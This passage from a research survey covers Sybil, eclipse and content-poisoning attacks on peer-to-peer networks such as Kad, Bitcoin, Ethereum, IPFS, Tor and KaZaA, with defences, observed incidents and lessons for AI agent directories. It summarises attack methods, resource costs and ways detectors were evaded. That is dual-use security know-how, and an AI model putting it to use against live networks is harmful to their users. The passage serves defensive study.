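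From these results, Wang and colleagues estimated that one workstation with a 100-megabit connection could capture 40% of all contact entries in under an hour and stop 75% of keyword searches. An attacker using only Sybil identities would have needed to run them for about 20 million node-hours to capture the same share, because each identity had to wait for honest nodes to list it.

New versions of eMule and aMule released in May and June 2008 added features meant to improve security, but the attacks still worked with the same resources. *Evaluation of Sybil Attacks Protection Schemes in KAD* (2009) tested three protections in later versions: tracking messages to stop floods, limiting nodes by IP address, and verifying identities. Together they stopped the earlier attacks, but an attacker with limited resources could still control a small part of the network with a distributed eclipse attack.

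Steiner and colleagues thought that theoretical defences such as constrained contact lists and audits were impractical. They suggested instead that a central office issue identifiers tied to mobile phone numbers. They admitted that a central component is a single point of failure, but said that file-sharing networks with one often worked quite well.

### Bitcoin: the address list that survives a restart

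Every full Bitcoin node stores the same blockchain, so Bitcoin has no directory to search. A node needs connections to other nodes to learn about new transactions and blocks. It opens eight itself and accepts up to 116 from others, according to Heilman (2019), in *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks*.

*Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the first eclipse attacks on that network. The attacker fills the victim's saved list of addresses with hostile ones, so that the victim picks its contacts from them after its next restart. The underlying weakness was that new addresses could displace contacts that were still working (Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer, *Total Eclipse of the Heart*, 2020). According to *Low-Resource Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Marcus, Heilman and Goldberg, 2018),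 the attack requires hundreds of machines, each with its own internet address, which few people have unless they control a botnet or an internet provider.

*Attacking Bitcoin* (sprovoost.nl, 2022) points out that an eclipsed node still rejects invalid transactions and blocks. But the attacker may be able to lead the node onto a different branch of the blockchain and so deceive its owner about which payments the rest of the network accepts.

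Bitcoin's developers adopted several countermeasures after 2015. Prünster and colleagues judge that the most effective was to keep contacts that still respond instead of letting newcomers replace them. *A Stealthier Partitioning Attack against Bitcoin Peer-to-Peer Network* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by an operator of a large section of the internet. The operator gradually fills the victim's contact list with addresses whose traffic it can intercept, until all the victim's connections pass through its network. Requiring contacts to come from many different address ranges does little to stop this attacker, because it has so many ranges to choose from.

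### Ethereum: from two addresses to several hundred

In 2018, Marcus and colleagues showed that an attacker could isolate an Ethereum node using two machines with one internet address each. Ethereum's network had looked safer than Bitcoin's because its nodes opened 13 connections instead of eight and signed their messages.

Geth, the most popular Ethereum program, identified a node by its public key alone, and a single machine can create thousands of keys in seconds. Geth also allowed all 25 of a node's connections to be incoming, so an attacker could fill them after the node restarted, and the node might never open one of its own. Checking signatures did not prevent the attack, because the attacker owned all the keys that signed the messages.

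A limit on incoming connections would not have been enough, because Ethereum had also copied Kademlia's rule for sorting contacts by distance. Anyone can calculate these distances, so an attacker could predict which identifiers the victim would favour. Ethereum gained little from the rule because its nodes all store the same blockchain and don't need to find out which node holds a particular item. Marcus and colleagues recommended keeping the sorting secret and identifying each node by both its address and its key.

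They reported the attacks on 9 January 2018, and geth 1.8 included several of their countermeasures five weeks later. Henningsen and colleagues still succeeded against geth 1.8.0, again with two addresses but this time without needing a restart, according to *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The two addresses only had to come from different ranges.

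Shi and colleagues studied Ethereum after its 2022 switch to proof of stake, under which participants lock up deposits to take part in producing blocks. In the version of geth they analysed, from May 2024, a restarting node could find honest contacts through its records of nodes it had met, a few fixed starting points and a downloadable official list of nodes. Geth also limited how many contacts could come from one address range.

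The team found that hostile nodes could accumulate in the saved records. An automated program compiles the official list by exploring the network, and it ranks nodes by how reliably they respond, regardless of who runs them. Honest nodes on the list were often nearly full. Of more than 2,000 public nodes, over 80% had room for at most ten more connections. An attacker who took the remaining places could leave a restarting node with few honest nodes to connect to.

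The researchers tried this on Sepolia, a public test network, where they found 321 nodes with free places and filled about 90% of them within two hours. They then restarted a victim whose copy of the official list had hostile entries in half its places. All the victim's outgoing connections went to the attacker in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 before the attacker had taken the other nodes' free places. In separate trials, the attacker captured all incoming connections in all 30 attempts on Sepolia and in 24 of 40 on the main network.

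The study's 95% success rate comes from those 19 trials and does not measure how often the attack would isolate an ordinary node on the main network. The researchers simulated the corrupted list, which they estimate would take an attacker 100 days to produce, and switched off some address limits on the victims so that the attack needed fewer addresses. They attacked only the program that handles transactions, but an Ethereum node also runs a separate program for blocks, which has its own network.

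The study estimates that the full attack requires 304 internet addresses on Sepolia and 720 on the main network. That is at least 150 times the two addresses needed in 2018, so changes made since then have made attacks harder. However, the attack still depends on the node restarting. Geth had 56 releases in 32 months, and installing one generally means restarting the node. An operator who promptly installs every update, as security advice recommends, gives an attacker an opportunity about every 17 days. Ethereum's developers acknowledged the report but had not released a final fix when the study appeared in January 2026.

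### IPFS: a node that disconnects itself

An IPFS node keeps hundreds of connections and regularly drops the least useful. In 2020, nodes ranked their connections by points, and Prünster and colleagues found that hostile nodes could earn these points easily. The victim would then drop its honest contacts on its own, without having to be restarted.

In 100 trials against newly started nodes, the attacker took over the victim's whole contact table in under ten minutes and cut it off completely within 50 minutes about 75% of the time. Preparation cost less than €2,000, mainly for a computer and disks to generate and store 146 billion identifiers, which could be reused against any victim. Each attack then cost about three cents an hour. The team multiplied this by the roughly 3,000 nodes that outsiders could reach and estimated that disrupting the whole network would cost €93 an hour, but nobody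 tested that figure.

Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS, responded with a series of releases. Version 0.5, in April 2020, made nodes keep a record of contacts after a connection closed. The researchers then got permission to attack one of the company's own bootstrap nodes, which introduce newcomers to the network. The node's honest contacts fell from over 200 to below 100 within an hour, but Protocol Labs estimated that a complete takeover would take several days. Version 0.6 limited how many contacts could share an address, which raised the attacker's cost by a further factor of more than 100. Version 0.7 broke compatibility with the vulnerable versions, so operators who had not updated could no longer take part. This is the clearest case here of a repair that worked, although Prünster and colleagues warned that the general problem of deciding which connections to keep remained.

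### IPFS: a record that nobody can find

Those repairs protected a node's contacts but left individual directory entries exposed. To share a file on IPFS, a node publishes a provider record, which links the file's hash to the node that has the file. The 20 nodes whose identifiers are closest to the hash store the record. A node's identifier is a hash of its public key, so an attacker can get identifiers close to the file's hash only by generating keys until some produce them.

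Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023), in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, used 45 Sybil identities on a single machine to hide their own test files from 99% of searches on the live network. The attack cost about $4. An attacker needs more than 20 identities because searches from different places don't always find the same 20 closest nodes. If honest nodes already hold the record, the attacker also has to wait up to 48 hours for their copies to expire.

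Limits on addresses hardly affect an attack that needs so few identities, so the researchers looked for clusters of identifiers instead. Honest identifiers are random, so half of all nodes share the first binary digit with any given key, a quarter share the first two, and so on. In a network of 13,000 nodes, about 25 should share the first nine digits with a key, and usually none shares the first 15. If a search returns 20 nodes that share the first 15 digits with the key, somebody has almost certainly placed them there deliberately.

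To turn this into a test, a node records the number of digits x that each of the 20 closest nodes shares with the key. It then compares the observed distribution q(x) with the distribution p(x) that random identifiers would produce:

D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

D is zero when the distributions match. If p gave a certain number of shared digits a probability of 5%, and all 20 nodes shared exactly that number, D would be ln 20, or about 3. The node raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. It needs the network's size to calculate p, and estimates that size from how densely nodes lie around random keys. To distort the estimate much, an attacker would need about as many Sybil identities as the network has nodes.

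After an alarm, the publisher sends its record to every node in the region expected to contain 20 honest nodes, no matter how many Sybil identities are also there. The record still reaches the honest nodes because the attacker cannot remove them. In live tests, the alarm detected about 99% of attacks and went off in 4% of cases without an attack. Sending the record to the whole region defeated every detected attack.

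De Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025), in *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, found a way to evade this detection method. Random identifiers sometimes cluster by chance, so the alarm threshold has to allow some clustering. By staying within that limit, the researchers could place on average 14 Sybil identities among the 20 closest nodes without triggering an alarm. Six honest nodes would still hold the record, but an IPFS search ends once it has collected a certain number of records, genuine or not. Hostile nodes reached early in the search could therefore end it by returning fake records. In 2008, Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in Kad, where a hostile node could end a keyword search by returning enough false matches.

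The attack stopped nearly half of all searches for five test files by the end of the second day and about 80% from the tenth day on. It started slowly because IPFS nodes favour contacts they have had for a long time.

The same team then tested defences. It dropped the alarm and had publishers always send records to all nodes within a certain distance of the key. This made storage safer, but attackers could still end searches early just as easily. The team therefore also made searches collect more records before stopping and split each search into three separate paths, so that a hostile node on one path could not influence the others.

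| Defence against the 2025 attack | Searches that found the file |
|---|---|
| Alarm, with wider storage after an alarm | 18% |
| Wider storage every time | 28% |
| Wider storage, and searches that collect more records | 88% |
| Wider storage, and searches that collect many more records | 100% |
| Wider storage, and three separate search paths | 100% |

Wider storage added only about two messages per publication for an established node. Separate paths added more overhead, raising the number of nodes contacted in a search from about 22 to 56. The perfect scores come from 25 searches each, which is too few to rule out a true failure rate of around 10%, and the Sybil identities did not adapt to the new defences as a real attacker might.

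### Which fixes reached users, and which held

Sridhar and colleagues reported the problem to Protocol Labs in June 2021, and they wrote in their 2023 paper that the next release of the underlying software would include a fix. The 2025 study found that version 0.33 of Kubo, the main IPFS program, still lacked the fix, so the original attack, which needs fewer resources, still worked. Kubo also did not keep search paths separate, although the first description of IPFS in 2014 had called for this.

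| Fix | Networks | What later studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on contacts per address range | Kad, Ethereum, IPFS | Attackers got round them with two addresses on Ethereum after geth 1.8; Shi and colleagues estimate several hundred for a newer version |
| Keeping old contacts | Bitcoin, IPFS | Slows attackers down, but hostile nodes can become old contacts too |
| Secret sorting of contacts | Recommended for Ethereum | The geth version of May 2024 still sorted contacts by public distance |
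| Alarm based on identifier density | Proposed for IPFS | De Moura Netto and colleagues stayed below the threshold |
| Wider storage of records | Proposed for IPFS | Fails alone if false records can end a search early |

An address limit helps more against attacks that require many identities. Cutting off an IPFS node in 2020 took hundreds of connections, and the limit made that far more expensive. Hiding a record takes only a few dozen nodes, so the limit helps less. IPFS also applied its limit to contact lists but not to searches, so a search could still pass through many nodes at one address.

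Keeping old contacts uses few resources and doesn't require a node to judge which peers are hostile. This may explain why it worked well on both Bitcoin and IPFS. But it only protects nodes that already have honest contacts. A new node has none, and the restarted Ethereum nodes show that saved records help only if most of the peers in them are honest.

Secret sorting suits networks such as Ethereum, where nodes use Kademlia only to discover one another. Prünster and colleagues rule it out for IPFS, because all nodes there must agree on which nodes are closest to a key to find the data stored under it. Agent directories built on a DHT have the same requirement.

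### Why a hash reveals changes but not omissions

These attacks on IPFS targeted the records that searchers use to locate a file. IPFS does not authenticate those records, and a searcher who receives none has no file to check against its hash. The attacks did not alter any files, since a hash check like the one in AGNTCY's directory would have exposed the change.

An honest node can return an empty reply for many reasons. The publisher may have gone offline, the record may have expired, or the node that should hold it may have just joined. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that a searcher cannot gradually identify and exclude hostile nodes by scoring their answers, because honest nodes often give the same answers. Similarly, a Bitcoin node can check that each block it receives is valid, but not that its contacts have passed on every block they have.

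A node can notice an omission only if it has an independent idea of what it should have received. The density test provides one for the nodes around a key, and the AetherWeave protocol described earlier provides one for the number of members. Searching along separate paths instead gives an honest node a chance to deliver what a hostile one withheld.

### What this means for AGNTCY's directory

The security model in the 2025 paper by Muscariello and colleagues concentrates on forgery. One design goal is that compromising a single component should not let anyone forge data undetected. The paper assumes that the directory's DHT nodes are "honest-but-curious", meaning they may snoop but not cheat, and relies on mismatched hashes or missing signatures to expose malicious entries. Its seven listed threats include altered records, forged signatures and outdated lists, but not nodes that withhold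 entries, as the hostile nodes did in the 2023 attack on IPFS.

The list does include Sybil identities that announce false entries. The paper requires whoever announces an entry to host the corresponding file, so that others can fetch and check it. This rules out announcements without a hosted file, but hosting a small file takes few resources. The paper mentions rate limits and deposits only as possible additions in "future DHT hardening". Outdated lists still have valid hashes, and clients may check a version number to detect them, but the design doesn't require this.

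None of the studies in this section attacked an agent directory, so applying their results to one is an inference. The inference is strongest for properties that come with the shared Kademlia software, such as identifiers derived from freely generated keys and storage on the nodes closest to an entry. A directory's version and configuration determine whether it has the flaw that ends searches early.

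Two differences could make an agent directory more exposed than IPFS. On IPFS, an attacker usually learns a file's key only when somebody publishes the file, and may then have to wait for existing records to expire. AGNTCY derives its search keys from a standard, public list of skill names that rarely change. The second difference is network size. With fewer honest nodes, the nearest one is likely to be farther from a given key, so an attacker has to generate fewer identifiers to get closer.

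These attacks all require the attacker to run nodes. Anyone can run one on IPFS, but AGNTCY's production network admits only approved organisations, so an outsider could not repeat the $4 attack from 2023 there. An approved organisation, or someone who had broken into one, might be able to, because approval alone does not stop one member from running all the nodes closest to an entry.

A network with vetted members has defences that IPFS lacks. Each member's credentials include its domain, so the software could require several organisations to store each entry. If the directory had only a few dozen nodes, a searcher could also query all of them, and hostile nodes would gain nothing by being closest to the key.

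## False identities and poisoned content observed in the wild

Researchers staged the attacks described above and published what they had done. To find out whether anyone else runs Sybil identities or plants false content, researchers have to look for traces in networks they do not control, and they often cannot tell who is responsible or why. The most detailed evidence comes from the file-sharing networks BitTorrent and KaZaA, and from Tor, which hides its users' internet addresses by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers.

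### BitTorrent: nodes that answered to any identifier

BitTorrent's main DHT maps a file's hash to the computers that share the file. In 2012, Wang and Kangasharju estimated in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT* that the DHT contained about 300,000 Sybil identities. They had sampled the network every half hour since December 2010 and set traps after noticing odd behaviour.

In one trap, the researchers searched for a random identifier. BitTorrent identifiers are 160 bits long, so a random one almost certainly belongs to no node, but some nodes claimed it as their own. In another trap, the researchers requested hashes that matched no file and were close to their own node's identifier. Nodes that handle such a request have no reason to search for the hash themselves, so anyone who then asked the researchers' node for it had probably been recording other people's searches.

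One party using rented Amazon servers held 56% of the Sybil identities seen in 2011. Its crude program presented between 80,000 and 290,000 of them. When another node checked whether one of these identities was still online, the program replied with a random identifier, and it ignored requests for files. This took so little work that a few machines could log much of what BitTorrent users published. A smaller set of Amazon servers ran software with the same programming errors. Wang and Kangasharju suspected that both sets had the same owner, although information they fed to one set never turned up at the other.

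Another 27% of the Sybil identities used addresses belonging to a large international internet provider. For each file, their operator claimed an identifier one higher than the file's hash, so that searches would end at its nodes. The researchers guessed that the provider wanted its customers to download from one another to save the cost of carrying traffic from other networks. To test this, they requested eight files from inside the provider's network and from outside it. For the six popular files, the inside client received a much higher proportion of addresses within the network than the outside client did, over 90% in the most extreme case.

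The provider had captured directory entries much as an eclipse attacker would, but it used them to return genuine results selected to suit its business. Its customers may have got faster downloads. Wang and Kangasharju saw no openly malicious behaviour from either party, though they warned that both could have hijacked large parts of the network. They also warned that Sybil identities distort research. Researchers who measure how long users stay online by contacting them repeatedly would count the Amazon identities as extremely loyal users, because those identities always replied.

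The traps worked because both parties broke BitTorrent's rules in recognisable ways. A party that ran ordinary software under thousands of identifiers and quietly kept a log would have escaped detection. The density test proposed for IPFS would not have caught it either, because Sybil identities spread evenly across a DHT raise the density everywhere. Wang and Kangasharju recommended that nodes check whether a contact still replies under the identifier it gave earlier. This check would have forced the Amazon party to keep track of its identifiers, which takes more computing power.

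### Tor: relays that resembled one another

Tor normally sends a connection through three relays. The entry relay's operator can see the user's address, and the exit relay's operator can see the destination and read or alter unencrypted traffic. Someone who runs both can link the user to the destination by comparing the timing of the traffic. A group of directory authorities votes every hour on which relays to list, and the Tor Project, the organisation that maintains Tor, archives the lists.

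Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, searched 72,061 hourly lists from October 2007 to January 2016, together with nearly 35 million descriptions that relays had uploaded of their own configuration. The team assumed that a person who runs many relays usually sets them up alike and restarts them together. Its program, sybilhunter, therefore looked for unusual numbers of relays arriving or leaving at once. It calculated the share of new relays in each list as

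α = |Cₜ \ Cₜ₋₁| / |Cₜ|

where Cₜ is the set of relays listed in hour t, and the numerator counts those that were missing an hour earlier. If 350 of 7,000 relays are new, α is 5%. The Tor Project already had a simpler alarm that went off when 50 or more unknown relays appeared in one list. On the whole archive it went off 47 times, each time for something worth investigating. The median list contained only six unknown relays.

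Sybilhunter also drew an image of each month's relay uptime, with one column per relay and one row per hour, and placed relays that were online at similar hours side by side. Relays that one person had switched on and off together showed up as a solid block. Another test looked for relays that kept changing their identifiers. Tor has a small DHT that stores the information users need to reach hidden websites, and the operator of such a relay may be trying to move it close to a particular entry. The program could also start from a known malicious relay and rank all others by how many characters of their configuration differed.

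Separately, the team sent test traffic through Tor's exit relays for 18 months and checked whether it came back altered. This exposed 251 malicious exits. The study describes 20 groups in all, including these:

| Group | Peak | Identities | Probable purpose | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanetLab | June 2010 | 595 | Research on large networks | Arrivals, uptime |
| "trotsky" | October 2010 | 649 | Part of a botnet | Similar configuration |
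| Amazon EC2 | February 2013 | 1,424 | Research on hidden websites | Changing identifiers, arrivals, uptime |
| LizardNSA | December 2014 | 4,615 | Mischief | Arrivals, uptime |
| "redirect", three waves | January to March 2015 | 26, 17 and 24 | Theft of logins to Bitcoin sites | Test traffic only |
| "rewrite", four waves | April 2015 to January 2016 | 71, 55, 8 and 42 | Theft of Bitcoin payments | Test traffic, and uptime in one wave |

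The largest group, LizardNSA's relays, did little damage. They appeared suddenly in Google's cloud, and Tor's directory authorities began rejecting them after ten hours, before they had been online long enough to serve in the DHT for hidden websites. If they had joined it, they would have made up almost half of its nodes.

The groups that stole from users were much smaller and harder to find. "Redirect" began with two relays in May 2014, grew slowly and went undiscovered until January 2015. Its relays had different names, ports and software versions, and only their identical attack on users linked them. Whenever the authorities blocked one wave, another surfaced. Sybilhunter missed six of the 20 groups, and all six were waves of "redirect" or "rewrite".

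The search for similar configurations shows the same weakness. Winter and colleagues tested it on groups of relays whose operators openly declare a common owner, and 66% of searches found every member. No search found every member of a malicious group, and most found between 30% and 60%. Even these figures are probably too favourable, since the team could test the method only on groups that somebody had already discovered.

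Test traffic is better at finding disguised relays, but only if they tamper with something. A relay that forwards everything correctly while keeping a record for its owner passes every test.

### The relay groups that came later

One group may have carried out a Sybil attack on the Tor network. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, a relay operator and researcher known as nusenu noticed a pattern among relays without contact details in 2019 and traced it back to 2017. The group, which nusenu named KAX17, ran more than 900 relays at its peak, out of 9,000 to 10,000 in the network. At one point, a Tor user had a 16% chance of entering the network through one of the group's relays, a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one.

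Tor users keep the same entry relay for a long time. If the entry and exit figures applied at the same time, users with a KAX17 entry relay would have had KAX17 at both ends of up to one path in 20. Tor's software avoids putting two relays from the same address range or the same declared owner on one path. But KAX17 declared no common owner, and its relays were spread over more than 50 networks.

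The Tor Project had seen signs of KAX17 without understanding them. In December 2020, according to *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022), staff noticed dozens of relays joining at exactly midnight on the first day of a month and then slowly disappearing. They suspected a bug in Tor. In September 2021 they had some suspicious relays removed, but similar ones kept appearing. A tip from an anonymous user exposed the group that October, and the monthly arrivals stopped once staff were watching closely. gk blames the delay mainly on a lack of staff and tools, and writes that the Tor Project still doesn't know what the group wanted.

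Another group, which wanted money, ran exit relays from January 2020 that removed the encryption from connections to cryptocurrency services, probably to replace the addresses to which users were sending payments, according to The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year*. SecurityWeek reported that Tor users had a 23.95% chance of getting one of the group's exits on 22 May 2020. nusenu exposed the group that August, but it recovered. Its share of exit capacity was more than 27% in early February 2021 and averaged above 14% over 12 months, according to The Hacker News' *Over 25% Of Tor Exit Relays Spied On Users' Dark Web Activities* (2021). gk expected more from a planned version of Tor's browser that would require encrypted connections by default, because malicious exits would then have much less to gain.

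The most recent large group of new identities appeared on 20 November 2025, when somebody added about 900 relays in a day. In the discussion *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20*, nusenu (2025) pointed out that they imitated the names of well-known operators' relays. One volunteer, who ran only five relays, found six copies of one of them, each with contact details stolen from a different operator. The volunteer had noticed a single copy weeks earlier but dismissed it as a coincidence. The authorities soon rejected the new relays, whose purpose remains unknown. Many honest operators responded by publishing proof on their own web domains of which relays were theirs. According to a reply in that discussion, this raised the number of verified relays by about 1,000 in 48 hours, to some 3,000 out of 10,000.

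In the next large incident, the attackers used relays that honest people already ran, so verifying ownership would not have prevented it. In October 2026 a researcher logging in to a server through Tor got a warning that the server's key had changed. KABA.CX's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) reports that the researcher then tested all of the roughly 3,000 exits and found that 333 redirected such logins to the same 12 machines, which could steal passwords. The attackers had apparently broken into the relays in August and waited. How they got in is still unclear.

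The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (2026) cites an analysis of Tor's public records with a somewhat higher count. It found 377 relays, belonging to 59 operators, that switched to the attackers' settings in the first four days of October. At the peak they made up 7.46% of exit capacity. According to the analysis, the matching settings don't prove that attackers controlled every relay. Three days after the researcher's warning, none of these relays was still in use as an exit. KAX17 had lasted about four years, probably because its relays did nothing users would notice.

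The Tor Project's *Mitigating Malicious Relays* now calls it "nearly impossible" to keep bad relays out of an open network. The organisation relies on scans, investigations and reports from volunteers.

### KaZaA: songs that would not play

KaZaA suffered large-scale poisoning. In 2004 it was the most popular file-sharing program, with more than three million active users on a typical day. It identified each file by a hash of both the recording and its description, so two people who copied the same CD usually produced two different versions. A search for the song "My Band" could lead to any of 49,447 versions, in about 1.8 million copies.

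In *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues collected file-sharing listings for seven recent hit songs and downloaded the most popular versions. Their program counted a version as polluted if it would not decode or if its length differed from the CD version's by more than 10%. By this test, the share of polluted copies ranged from 19% for "Ocean Avenue" to 77% for "My Band" and exceeded half for four of the seven songs.

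To check the program, the team listened to all 651 versions of two songs that it had passed as clean. Fifty were polluted, often because somebody had put the new song's title on a different recording, so the real pollution figures were probably higher. The team wrote that the program never marked a good file as polluted, though a genuine remix could have failed the length test.

Companies such as Overpeer openly offered to pollute file-sharing networks for record labels and film studios. The team did not trace individual files to these companies but inferred that most of the pollution was deliberate. Accidental damage should affect old songs too, yet for three of five older hits, less than 2% of copies were polluted. Among the recent songs, those with the most copies tended to be the most polluted.

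Users who didn't check their downloads and delete bad files unintentionally helped to distribute them, because downloads went into a shared folder from which other people copied them. For the two songs that Liang and colleagues describe, the polluted share barely changed over 19 days. KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of copies had a rating. Some users posted the hashes of good files on websites, but the researchers doubted that this would work because people constantly created new versions, both good and bad.

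BitTorrent software checks each piece of a file as it arrives, so a false piece wastes time but doesn't spoil the file. Attackers still targeted the pieces and the connections between downloaders, according to earlier measurements by Dhungel and colleagues that Wang and Kangasharju mention. The check doesn't protect someone who has picked the hash of a false file from a search result, because that file matches its hash.

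### What shared patterns cannot reveal

Most of these discoveries started with a trait that the false identities or files shared. The counts are therefore minimums, as Winter and colleagues say of their own, and the known cases overrepresent careless attackers. Nobody can estimate how many careful attackers the studies missed, because no complete list of Sybil identities exists to compare with the results.

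Similar configurations can also implicate innocent operators. The relays of November 2025 used names and contact details copied from honest operators, so a search for similar configurations would probably have grouped some honest relays with their imitators. In the October 2026 case, the shared settings identified the affected relays, but their 59 operators were victims.

Research experiments can also be mistaken for malicious attacks. The teams that attacked Kad and IPFS ran clusters of Sybil identities that an outside observer could not have distinguished from a criminal's, and Wang and Kangasharju's traps would have caught a crawler that was recording searches for a study. Volunteers wondered whether a naive researcher was behind the attack in November 2025. nusenu argued that KAX17 was not academic work partly because researchers usually run fewer than 100 relays, but the PlanetLab group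 in Winter and colleagues' table had several hundred. A stronger reason to doubt that KAX17 was research is that its operator replaced relays after they were removed and argued on Tor's mailing list against removing them, using an email address that had appeared on some of the relays.

A group run for research can still be harmful. One of the groups that Winter and colleagues list as research tried to identify users of hidden websites. It had 121 relays by the end of January 2014, and the Tor Project did not block it until July.

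### Motives that agent networks may share

None of these networks handled tasks for AI agents, so what follows is inference, which seems strongest for surveillance. The Amazon party in BitTorrent, and perhaps KAX17, gained from being able to watch. In an agent directory built on a DHT, searches also pass through other members' machines and can reveal which services a company is looking for. If strangers can add nodes and read the searches, somebody may find it worthwhile to run many well-behaved nodes to monitor them. Tests of whether searches succeed would not expose these nodes.

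Theft is likely wherever an intermediary can read or change payment details, as the malicious Tor exits could. An assistant that sends a means of payment to a stranger's agent creates a similar opportunity. If the comparison holds, protecting the payment may deter more attackers than trying to identify them all. The Tor Project reasoned the same way about encrypted connections.

Some of the parties behind false identities and content were established businesses. The internet provider wanted to save on traffic, and the record industry wanted to make a rival means of distribution useless. Suppliers of agents will also have a commercial interest in which agents a search returns. Pollution on KaZaA was heaviest for the most popular songs. The most popular skills in an agent directory may likewise attract the most false entries if searchers cannot check an entry's quality before they use it.

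Attackers on Tor also came back after each removal. Operators of agent networks where new identities are easy to create should expect the same, and would need people to keep looking for attackers. Even with a paid team and a public archive of every relay, the Tor Project needed outside help to find both KAX17 and the hijacked exits. Investigators would have less to search if an agent registry kept no history of who joined and when.

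## Tests that make identities cost something

Many of the false identities in the cases above required almost no resources from their owners. A network can change that by requiring each identity to use up or lock up something scarce: computing time, disk space, an internet address, money or a person's attention. Douceur's lemmas rule out using such tests to count participants exactly. A test can still be worthwhile if it makes a harmful number of identities impractical for an attacker to obtain and remains manageable for everyone else.

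### Computation: an hour for a user, a second for a graphics card

The usual test of computing power is the hash puzzle described earlier, which takes many attempts to solve and one to check. Every member uses electricity and waits while solving it, and members with slow machines wait longest.

Suppose an agent directory requires each new identity to solve a puzzle that takes one core of an ordinary laptop an hour on average. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, measured 6.1 million hashes per second on one core, so the puzzle requires about 22 billion attempts. The lowest cloud price they found was about $0.016 per core-hour. If a rented core is as fast as the laptop's, an attacker pays about $16 for a thousand identities and $16,000 for a million.

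Specialised hardware makes the gap much wider. The table uses speeds that Maleki and colleagues collected for a gaming graphics card and a Bitcoin mining machine.

| Hardware | Average time per identity | Identities per day |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop core | 1 hour | 24 |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | About 1 second | About 83,000 |
| Antminer S21 mining machine | About 55 millionths of a second | About 1.6 billion |

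The last row applies only if the puzzle uses the hash function that the mining machine was built to compute. The graphics card has no such restriction. Assuming the card rents for $1 an hour, which is not a published price, each identity costs about 0.03 cents.

Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same. To raise the attacker's cost to $1 per identity, the directory would need a puzzle that takes the laptop core more than four months to solve. Puzzles that need a lot of memory narrow the gap, but an attacker can still solve many of them in parallel. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton reached a similar conclusion about requiring email senders to solve puzzles, as Maleki and colleagues recount in *Identity Amortization*. Spammers controlled so many hijacked computers that any puzzle hard enough to stop them would also have burdened legitimate senders.

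### Paying once or paying repeatedly

Another weakness of a one-time puzzle is that an attacker can save up identities. At the cloud price above, an attacker who buys 100 a day would have 36,500 after a year, for less than $600.

*S/Kademlia* (Baumgart and Mies, 2008) proposed two one-time puzzles for Kademlia networks. In the first, a node generates key pairs until the double hash of a public key starts with c₁ zero bits. The single hash of that key becomes the node's identifier. This mainly hinders eclipse attacks, because an attacker who wants an identifier close to a particular directory entry has to find a key that both solves the puzzle and gives an identifier in the right place. Each additional zero bit required doubles this work. In the second puzzle, the node looks for a number that, combined with its identifier, hashes to a value starting with c₂ zero bits. The network can raise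 c₂ as computers get faster.

In Baumgart and Mies's scheme, creating each identifier takes work on the order of 2^c₁ + 2^c₂, while checking one takes a small, constant amount. The scheme doesn't limit how many identifiers an attacker can create. Baumgart and Mies accept that puzzles only impede a Sybil attack, and they prefer certificates from a trusted authority while a network is still small.

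Recurring puzzles prevent an attacker from accumulating identities over time, provided that nobody can solve the puzzles in advance. A central server could ensure this by publishing a new random number for each round. Borisov's 2006 talk *Client Puzzles and Sybil Attacks* describes a scheme for networks without a central server. Every node keeps sending out challenges, which other nodes combine with more challenges and pass on. When someone else solves a puzzle, each node can confirm that the work is new by checking that the puzzle included a challenge the node recently sent. An attacker with a graphics card could still do the work of thousands of laptops.

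Someone also has to issue the tests, and *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, by Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov, shows how this can go wrong. If every node regularly tests all its contacts, each node can keep only a limited number of them. That suits a DHT, in which nodes have few neighbours, but not a server with thousands of clients. If each node instead tests another at random, some honest nodes will by chance receive several tests at once and fail them. Attackers can also send one node so many tests that the network expels it.

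Even recurring puzzles may cost an attacker less than they seem to. Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that computing power is mostly a one-time purchase, so its owner can recover the cost over time. They also note that some attacks need very few identities. Two are enough to link a Tor user to a destination if they happen to be at both ends of the connection.

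Maleki and colleagues propose a recurring test that greatly reduces the advantage of fast hardware. At the start of each period, a public source publishes an unpredictable number. Each identity combines that number with its own key and carries out a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. All identities must deliver their final results by the same deadline. More processors do not speed up a single chain, and the work for one key is useless for another. The fastest known processor is only two to eight times as fast as an ordinary one at this task, and the team estimates a factor of 28 for a hypothetical special-purpose chip.

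In tests, an attacker with eight cores tried to keep up to 32 identities active but never managed more than eight in any period. A separate calculation gives the share of active identities an attacker could hold in a network with 10,000 honest members. For chains, the calculation assumes that the attacker's cores are seven times as fast as the members' machines.

| Recurring test | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share of identities |
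|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | 1 graphics card | 26% |
| Hash puzzle | 10 graphics cards | 78% |
| Chain of calculations | 100 cores | 6.5% |
| Chain of calculations | 1,000 cores | 41% |

The chains force an attacker to run many processors at once, but processors are cheap to rent. At $0.016 per core-hour, 1,000 cores cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. A dishonest booking agent might steal much more than that. Cores seven times as fast as a member's machine would probably cost more, but perhaps not enough to change the conclusion. The scheme also depends on a trustworthy public log of when each result arrived. The team did not measure how long phones would need.

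### Making attackers spend more than honest members

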